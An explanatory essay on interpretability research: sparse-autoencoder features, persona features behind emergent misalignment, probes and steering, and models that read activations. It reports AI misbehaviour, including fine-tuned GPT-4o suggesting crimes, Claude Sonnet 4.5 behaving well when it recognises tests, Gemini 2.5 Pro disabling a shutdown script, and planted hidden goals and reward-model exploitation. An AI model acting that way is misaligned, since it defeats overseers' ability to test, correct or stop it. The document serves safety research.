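Most of a dictionary's features are irrelevant to any one answer, because few are active at a time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token. A 20-token prompt can therefore activate at most 1,280 of them, or about 0.06%.

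Researchers can shorten the list further by estimating how much each active feature affects the output. Write $y$ for the score the model gives to a certain next token. Removing feature $i$ lowers that score by roughly

$$\text{effect}_i \approx c_i\,(\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, y)$$

where $c_i$ is the feature's strength, $\mathbf{f}_i$ is its direction, and $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,y$ is the gradient, which gives how fast the score changes as the activation moves in each direction. A feature with a strength of 20 and a slope of 0.01 along its direction has an effect of about 0.2. Another with a strength of only 5 and a slope of 0.3 has an effect of about 1.5, so the most active feature isn't always the most influential.

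One gradient calculation estimates the effect of every feature in the layer, so the method takes little compute. The estimates can be wrong when a feature's effect isn't proportional to how strongly it activates, so researchers usually remove the features with the largest estimated effects and rerun the model to check.

Templeton and colleagues selected features of Claude 3 Sonnet by their estimated effect on the output. They write that this "proved essential" for finding the features that mattered to the model's computations, and it also helped them find features that contribute to its refusals. Attribution graphs apply a similar idea across many layers. Both methods leave out inactive features, but comparing two prompts, or two versions of a model, can reveal them.

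### Ten features out of 2.1 million

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared two versions of a model to explain emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang's team got the same result by training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

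The researchers then looked for features that could explain the change:

1. They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out such answers through the original model and nine misaligned versions. They ranked all 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They amplified each of the 1,000 in the original model. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment.
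3. They tested each of the 40 at 15 strengths and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.
4. They read the passages that activated those ten most strongly, with help from labels written by OpenAI's o3 model.

At five minutes per feature, reading ten takes less than an hour, while reading the whole dictionary would take about 88 person-years.

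The feature with the largest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. When the researchers amplified the feature in the original GPT-4o and prompted the model for one wish, it generated a wish for unlimited control over people's lives. Suppressing the feature in the misaligned versions made them less misaligned. Its average activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from the aligned ones.

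Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model's behavior changes beyond the advice it gives.

This investigation needed a lot of software and a language model to grade answers, but it didn't need any labels until only ten features were left, so the strong form of (1) was false for this question.

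Searching a complete set of labels might even have worked worse than selecting features by their effect. One of the ten features is labeled "misc. fiction/narration" and another "first person narrative". Nobody searching for the cause of malicious advice would have picked either label, but amplifying either feature made the model misaligned. The labels don't explain why, so the researchers can use these two features but only partly understand them.

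In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on four open models. Amplifying a single feature in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering single features in misaligned models brought their misalignment rates nearly back to the original levels. The method therefore isn't limited to GPT-4o or OpenAI's own SAE.

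### What a comparison can miss

Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it and could detect it with a grader. The fine-tuning was also brief, so an SAE trained on the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one. Longer training might change the model too much for the SAE to work.

The researchers tested how much their results depended on the prompts by ranking the features again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A person who read the top 100 features, which takes about eight hours, would have come across all four. However, two of the original ten didn't make the top 1,000. They also don't know how to do the next step, testing which features cause misbehaviour, without prompts that bring it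 out.

A feature found this way can still give early warning. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Visible misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

But monitoring only the toxic persona feature can miss other problems. Some models fine-tuned on text written by people also gave a few malicious answers, and the feature was barely active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a separate effect, linked to incoherent answers.

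Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they rose, which leaves out any that fell. This matters because Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning also suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

A comparison also can't reveal a flaw that both versions share, because the flaw produces no difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds a set of persona directions before a misaligned model exists. This helps anticipate a known kind of failure, but the researchers knew what kind to look for because others had already discovered it.

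### Families and hierarchies

Another way to reduce the work is to understand features in groups. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that even a model with billions of features will turn out to be organised, much as a database can have many entries and still be easy to understand. Image models contain families of features that do the same job at different angles, sizes or colours, and the connections between them often follow the same pattern.

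Olah thinks language models have such families too, and gives the example of neurons that respond to a certain token in a certain language. With 1,000 tokens and 20 languages, the family could have 20,000 members. A person could describe it with one rule, a list of tokens and a list of languages, then check a few dozen members. The description would be wrong for any member that also did something else, so describing neurons by family saves the most work when exceptions don't matter.

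Olah also hopes that related features will be more closely connected than unrelated ones, which would let researchers find groups of features from the weights alone. An early experiment on an image model found signs of this. But Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured how well trained networks split into separate groups and found "highly enmeshed clusters". They could train networks to have smaller, more separate circuits by penalising connections between groups. This helps developers who plan for it, but not researchers studying an existing model. The enmeshed clusters don't refute Olah's idea, because he expected superposition to hide the groups until researchers found a way to undo superposition.

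Others have tried to build levels of generality into the dictionary. Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE in 2025 (cited in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, 2026). It trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to rebuild the activations by itself. The smallest therefore tends to learn general features, while the larger ones add detail.

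If every general feature split neatly into ten narrower ones, a dictionary of 34 million features would have about eight levels. A researcher looking for one narrow feature could read ten labels at each level and follow the best match down, reading about 80 labels in total. Absorption could make this search fail, because someone who started from the "sta" feature might never reach the "state" feature.

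Olah wanted this structure partly so that people could do the work themselves. He wrote his essay soon after OpenAI published its labels for GPT-2 XL, and he thought there was a significant chance that automation would become very important. But he preferred human analysis if it was possible at all. He admitted that this was partly a matter of taste, and compared AI-written explanations to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which people can't follow.

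Olah's more serious objection is that if one AI system checks another, both may fail for the same reason, so the check may not be trustworthy. If behavioural tests and interpretability each miss one problem in ten, together they miss one in 100 when their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten when they always miss the same problems. Olah accepts that his approach may not be enough and that interpretability may need AI. He suggests a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts.

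### Showing that nothing dangerous is there

None of these shortcuts is enough for someone who wants a guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues call the most ambitious version of this aim "enumerative safety", a term they credit to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work. Researchers would use a complete list of a model's features to explain its computations, and so guarantee that it won't do dangerous things such as deceive people.

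The appeal of a complete list comes from what testing can't do. Let $D(x)$ be 1 if the model deliberately deceives someone on input $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Ordinary tests estimate an average over some collection of inputs, but the guarantee covers every possible input:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] \approx 0 \qquad \text{versus} \qquad D(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every } x$$

Researchers can't test a model on every input, but a model has a finite number of parts. If they understood every part, they might be able to show that no input could make the model behave deceptively. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

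A complete list would have to include more than what each feature represents. A model that can recognise fraud or write a crime novel needs to represent deception in some way. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and dangerous information in Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying them influenced its answers. The researchers don't think the existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. It matters more when the features activate and which circuits they belong to. A guarantee would therefore have to be about connections, for example that no deception feature helps to choose what the model tells its users.

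CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than individual features. Features that look harmless could do harm together, as in Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks, so searching a complete list of features for dangerous ones wouldn't be enough.

### Why a sample isn't enough

Suppose reviewers check 300 labels chosen at random from 34 million and find no mistakes. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. That falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 1%. But an error rate near 1% could still mean about 340,000 wrong labels.

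The table shows how many labels they would have to check, without finding a mistake, to be 95% confident of a stricter limit.

| Wrong labels they want to rule out | Labels to check | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 or more | 300 | 25 hours |
| 3,400 or more | 30,000 | 1.25 person-years |
| 100 or more | 1 million | 42 person-years |
| Even one | 32.3 million | About 1,350 person-years |

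The last row follows because a sample of 95% of the labels has a 5% chance of missing any particular one. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every wrong label they see, which is unlikely when a wrong label fits all the passages they are shown.

Reviewers can find more problems per hour by first checking the features most likely to have them, such as those that became more active during fine-tuning or that strongly affect answers about sensitive subjects. But they will find only the kinds of problems that someone has thought of. Even if they find none, they can't put a limit on the number of errors among the features they skipped.

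The strong form of (1) is therefore true for a guarantee of this kind. People can't cheaply review millions of features, so anyone who takes this route needs automation. The guarantee also makes the greatest demands on (5), since a list with 340,000 mistakes in unknown places guarantees very little.

### The case for mapping everything

In a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, Cammarata argues that understanding the whole network "may be easier than understanding just the parts we care about ...". He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer supplies letters for the ones that cross it. He thinks it is useful to start from a concept like deception, but that the neurons contributing to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that nobody will discover without looking at them.

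The explanation of one neuron can constrain the explanation of another. Suppose a neuron fires on 36 + 59 and on 16 + 29. Its label could be "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" or "sums that end in 5". If its only strong inputs come from one neuron for numbers ending in 6 and another for numbers ending in 9, only the first label fits.

The first labels get almost none of this kind of help, but it grows with coverage. If each neuron has 20 important neighbours and researchers have labelled 1% of the network at random, a neuron has 0.2 labelled neighbours on average. At 90% coverage, it has 18.

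Researchers could label one neuron and its 20 neighbours instead of choosing neurons at random. Going one step further, to the neighbours' neighbours, would bring the total to about 420, which a person could label in a week. Five steps out, the total could exceed three million unless many neurons share neighbours. So the choice between a local map and a complete one depends on how far away a neuron can be and still help to explain another.

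Researchers could measure this by having an AI explainer label the same neurons twice, once with their neighbours' labels and once without, and testing which set better predicts what happens when a neuron is changed. The test should include some wrong labels among the neighbours, because an explainer that reads its own earlier labels could take a wrong one as support for another, and the errors could spread across a whole network.

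The persona study is the best evidence against needing a complete map, since Wang and colleagues didn't need one to find features that control a serious problem. Cammarata could reply that controlling a behaviour isn't the same as understanding it. Amplifying the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. None of the misaligned models behaved exactly as one would predict from any single feature. Wang and colleagues say that explaining how these features interact may require work on circuits.

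If Cammarata is right, even someone with a narrow question would do best to start from a map that only AI agents could produce. Automation would then be the easiest way to answer the question, but not the only way. He calls it "highly speculative" that studying networks this way might be most of what the field needs.

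## Starting from a chosen concept: probes and steering directions

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for may not need a list of units. They can collect text that contains the concept and text that doesn't, then look for a direction that separates the model's activations on the two. These methods don't label features, so they directly test premise (4), that no other route gives the understanding people want.

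### How to find a direction

Suppose the concept is harmful intent in a user's request. To train a linear probe, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests that are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Run each request through the model and record the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer.
3. Mark each vector with $y = 1$ if the request was harmful and $y = 0$ if it wasn't.
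4. Adjust a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ to make the average loss small.

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. The loss is small when $p$ is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

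A steering direction takes even less work. The researcher averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Adding $\alpha\mathbf{d}$ to the activations while the model writes pushes the model towards the concept, and subtracting it pushes the model away, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The same direction can also be used to detect harmful requests, because $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ tends to be higher for them.

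In an invented model where each activation is two numbers, harmful intent adds 2 to the first number, and the length of the request raises both numbers equally. The average activation is (3.5, 1.5) for the harmful requests below and (1.5, 1.5) for the harmless ones, so the difference between them is $\mathbf{d} = (2, 0)$. A probe with weights (4, −4) and an offset of −4 classifies all four examples correctly.

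| Request | Activation | Score along $\mathbf{d}$ | Probe's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, short | (0, 0) | 0 | 2% |
| Harmless, long | (3, 3) | 6 | 2% |
| Harmful, short | (2, 0) | 4 | 98% |
| Harmful, long | (5, 3) | 10 | 98% |

The probe is the better detector because it subtracts the effect of length. The difference of means scores the long harmless request higher than the short harmful one.

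The difference of means is better for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the long harmless request's activation gives (5, 3), exactly the activation of the long harmful one. A step of the same length in the probe's direction gives about (4.4, 1.6). The probe rates that point as almost certainly harmful, but no real request produces it. The model may not treat it as harmful, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for steering.

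### The case for working from the top down

Zou and colleagues described this approach in 2023 and called it representation engineering. It focuses on patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons or circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for representation engineering by comparing language models with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. They also doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to read without losing the rare cases, where the risks often are.

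If they are right, premise (1) is false as well as (4), because describing the units would be the wrong kind of explanation. But researchers have not agreed on which large-scale quantities to measure in language models, whereas meteorologists know to measure quantities such as pressure and temperature. The point about compression also applies to probes, which reduce a whole activation vector to one number. The analogy makes top-down methods plausible, but the case for them depends on how well they work.

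### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published results from testing them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They had expected that a probe using only a few SAE features would ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so outperform an ordinary probe on unfamiliar text.

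They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the training set didn't include. Some of the harmless examples contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals, so a detector that only looked for dangerous words would fail on them.

The ordinary probe scored an AUC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, meaning it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

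Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar examples and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If the second figure is a fall in AUC from 0.999, the probe put roughly 50 times as many pairs in the wrong order.

But SAE features had also helped the ordinary probe. While preparing the data, the researchers found that a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Otherwise the ordinary probe would presumably have learned to rely on punctuation.

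*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can also find such flaws. Smith and colleagues say one such method is to read the ordinary text on which a linear probe scores highest. They also mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAE features had a slight advantage, so the result doesn't hold for every task.

### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of how well different methods detect and steer 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. GPT-4o mini wrote the text containing each concept, and the supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept. Generating the examples cost less than a cent per concept.

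The detection test included misleading examples that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
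| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Linear artificial tomography comes from Zou and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' version pairs activations at random and finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. It barely beat the labelled SAE features at detection and did worse at steering, so the results support simple supervised methods more than representation engineering as a whole.

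In the two SAE rows, a feature chosen by its label scored only 0.695 at detecting text written to match that label, while one chosen using the training examples scored 0.917. The dictionary often contained a feature that tracked the concept well, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labelling pipeline, which they say favours concepts tied to particular tokens over more abstract ones. This makes premise (5) harder to defend for anyone who wants to find a feature by searching labels.

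The word-count classifier, which doesn't use the model's activations, scored 0.914, only slightly below the best methods. It did this well because text that a language model writes about a concept tends to contain telltale words. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found something the model uses.

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe steered less than half as well. The two-number example shows one way this can happen. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a 2014 brain-imaging paper for a similar warning, that the weights that best detect a signal may also reflect things other than that signal.

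Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They took labels from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own posts by topic, instead of asking a language model for them. They treated every SAE feature as a small probe, measured how often it fired in each post, and matched it with the tag it predicted best. The 50 best-matched features for a forum often steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench.

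Prompting still worked better, and its scores also rose with the new labels, perhaps because topics like "baseball" are easier to express than AxBench's labels. But the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for whether the answer expressed the concept, so easier topics can't explain all of SAE steering's improvement. Better labels, taken from tags people had already written, made the SAE more useful.

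Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another comparison, in which researchers tried to control the language of a model's answers. A difference of means computed from the model's activations scored 84.5, while one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### Why DeepMind changed its strategy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to understand networks almost completely. The team said this goal still seemed far out of reach, while the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. It also thought it had spent too long reducing the error in SAEs' reconstructions of activations without knowing whether this made SAEs more useful. It now prefers tasks with a measurable result that bears on a real safety problem,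 and tries the simplest method first.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how researchers computed a direction by subtracting the model's activations on prompts saying it was talking to a real user from those on prompts saying it was in a test. When the researchers removed this direction from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this task.

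In another case, the team could tell whether a worrying behaviour had an innocent cause without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

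These cases show that some important questions don't require a complete account, though one could still be useful, and the team doesn't claim otherwise. In a discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

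### Probes in Gemini

Probes have since moved from experiments into products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their work guided Google's use of probes in the public versions of Gemini.

Much of the appeal of probes is their low cost. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only one small calculation. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes are about as accurate as classifiers that prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

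The harder problem was text unlike the training examples, especially long text. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and ordinary ones −1. Ten harmful tokens in a 20-token request give an average of 2, but the same ten in a document of 10,000 tokens give −0.99. One of the new designs, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions:

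$$f = \sum_{k} \max_{j}\,(\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{y}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and $\mathbf{v}_k$ is one of the learned directions. With a single direction, both texts in the example would score 5.

The researchers also combined probes with a language model. The probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only those with intermediate probe scores. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

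Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations still cause errors, and the new designs do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. The success is therefore limited to detecting, with little compute, a kind of request that Google had already decided to look for.

This work also used automation. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs, found a probe design that beat most of the others. In AxBench, a language model wrote the training text. Someone who rejects automated labels can therefore still depend on AI for other parts of the work, but these methods don't require anyone to trust an AI-written account of what a unit means.

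### Concepts nobody thought to look for

A probe can only find a concept that someone has chosen. If a model misled its users in an unfamiliar way, a probe trained on familiar lies might miss it, and a researcher wouldn't know what other examples to collect.

Nanda accepts this limit. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". In his experience, SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses that researchers didn't expect, but they work less well than probes and steering directions when researchers already know the concept. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives examples of unexpected things SAEs have helped find, including features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, signs that a model plans ahead, and a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

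Those examples date from 2025 or earlier. A 2026 comparison by Vetter and colleagues is a partial example. It revealed the suppressed safety and identity features without a probe for each one, but the researchers already knew that the models misbehaved.

Discovery therefore seems to require a way to list units without choosing the concepts first. But the question-mark feature came from the top of a ranking, and a person can read the top entries without labels for the rest. The case for automated labels is strongest when no comparison reveals the problem and a researcher may have to look through the whole dictionary.

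### Correlates and mixtures

A probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the chosen concept, as the question marks and the word-count classifier show. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. It also cites a case in which an agent became less successful when researchers acted on alerts from a monitor with an AUC of 0.94.

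Researchers can reduce this risk by testing on examples that break the likely correlations. Smith and colleagues tested on requests that quoted harmful text for an innocent purpose. How much the remaining risk matters depends on the use. A spam filter can rely on a correlate as long as spam still contains it. Relying on one is riskier in a deception monitor, because a model or an attacker might produce deception without the correlate.

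A word like "deception" may also cover several mechanisms, and a direction computed from examples of one can miss the others. Suppose ordinary answers have the activation (0, 0), false statements (2, 0), and answers that leave out important facts (0, 2). The difference of means between false statements and ordinary answers is (2, 0), so omissions score zero. If the deceptive examples are half false statements and half omissions, the difference is (1, 1), and both kinds score 2.

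So a probe trained on both kinds can detect them but can't tell them apart. Steering a false statement by subtracting (1, 1) gives (1, −1), which removes only half of the false-statement signal and pushes the other number to a value that no example has. A third kind of deception, along a direction missing from the training data, would still score zero on this probe.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and that their probe combines many concepts at once. If so, the probe's score of 0.999 is compatible with the failure of every individual SAE feature. But the probe's weights wouldn't reveal which concepts it had combined. To find out, someone would have to break the probe's direction into parts and interpret each one, which would mean returning to features or neurons, though probably only a small share of them.

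### Detecting a concept and explaining a model

A probe alone doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, and even a successful intervention may not reveal how the model normally works. Still, the rise from 0% to 8% when Sonnet 4.5 was steered suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Making this causal claim didn't require labelling a dictionary. Because steering can also damage a model, the evidence is strongest if unrelated changes of the same size don't cause a similar rise.

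How much this counts against (4) depends on what people want. Probes are enough for someone who wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks, and steering was enough to show that a safety test had stopped working. For these purposes (4) is false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that usefulness isn't the same as understanding, and that researchers should be honest about which they are pursuing. If the goal is understanding, (4) is harder to dismiss, because the direction doesn't reveal how Sonnet recognises a test or how the recognition changes its answers. To find out, a researcher could trace which parts of the model write to that direction and which read from it. This would mean explaining the units involved in that behaviour, but not every unit in the model.

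## Models that read internal states, and explanations nobody has to read

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to read another model's activations and, in plain language, answer questions about them or describe them unprompted. These activation-reading models don't need a labelled dictionary. Other researchers don't need a person to read an explanation, and judge it by what it lets them calculate or prove. If either approach works, it counts against premise (4), that no other route gives the understanding people want.

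### Questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, described the task and a way to train a model for it:

1. Put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, in front of a conversation. Run both through the subject model and record its activations.
2. Have another language model write questions and answers about the instruction, such as how the assistant speaks.
3. Insert the recorded activations into a copy of the subject model, add a question as ordinary text, and train the copy to give the right answer.

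The copy never sees the instruction as text. Earlier methods inserted activations into a model without this training, and Barez and colleagues explain that such a model receives input unlike anything it has learned to process. Training fixes that, but they list how well the skill carries over to new kinds of activations as an open problem. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) also reports a failed outside attempt to reproduce the original system from its released code and trained model.

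Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a model that could answer almost any question. They expanded Pan's training data with yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added the task of predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations, which needs no human or AI labels because the text supplies the answer. The full training set had about a million examples.

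The question contains one placeholder character for each recorded activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the recorded activation $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ at that placeholder:

$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}$$

If $\mathbf{h}_i$ has length 10 and $\mathbf{v}_i$ has length 200, the formula shrinks $\mathbf{v}_i$ to length 10 and keeps its direction. The oracle can therefore take activations from any layer, or the difference between two models' activations, without separate adjustments for each. Explainers trained on single SAE features insert vectors in a similar way, but they describe one direction in a dictionary, while an oracle reads the model's state on a particular text. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on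 one high-end graphics processor.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a bottleneck between the two models. An encoder turns each activation $\mathbf{a}$ of Llama 3.1 8B into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions from that list alone:

$$\mathbf{a}' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b})$$

TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts and sets the rest to zero. The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on 48-token passages of web text. The subject model read the first 32 tokens, the encoder passed on concepts from tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumed about its user. The encoder never sees the question, so it has to choose concepts that help answer many different questions.

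### Descriptions that another model can reverse

All these systems need training questions with known answers, or text to predict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train on the activations themselves. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbaliser $V$ writes a description of an activation $\mathbf{h}$, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the error small:

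$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert_2^2$$

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs they turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each activation. After this stage, the descriptions recovered 30% to 40% of the variation in activations. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

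The method has helped to find a problem nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The strongest remaining argument for labelling a whole dictionary was that it makes such discoveries possible, but the researchers made this one without a dictionary.

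### Tests with a planted secret

Researchers test these methods by training a model to hide something and then trying to recover it. Karvonen's team used 20 models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and others that follow instructions hidden in base64 without mentioning them. They also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food.

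The hardest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included invented research on the biases of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive behind these odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the success rates.

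| What the model hides | Method | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word | Activation oracle | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
| An encoded instruction | Activation oracle | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
| Facts about invented people, in open models | Activation oracle | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained reading model |
| A harmful request disguised as a dream | Predictive concept decoder | 50% | Under 30% for every other method tested |
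| The motive behind odd habits | Agent with an NLA | 12–15% | Under 3% for an agent with other tools |

The comparisons favour the new methods, but most of the success rates are low. The oracle names the right word only 21% of the time, and it usually gives an answer even when there is no good evidence for one. That is acceptable if a researcher can check each suggestion, as with the Russian answers, but not if the oracle is the only evidence.

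Simpler methods are also still competitive. In one of Karvonen's three tests with secret-keeping models, a prompting trick that doesn't look inside the model did better than the oracle. The models that had learned facts about invented people gave the right answer over 80% of the time when asked directly. Reading activations is more useful when a model won't answer honestly.

Two later studies examined whether a verbaliser still works after its subject model changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lost little reconstruction accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers trained on four base models to twelve fine-tuned versions, each with a secret word, and the descriptions contained that word at 14% to 27% of token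 positions. An auditor may therefore not need to train a new verbaliser for every version of a model, whereas a new SAE usually needs new labels.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

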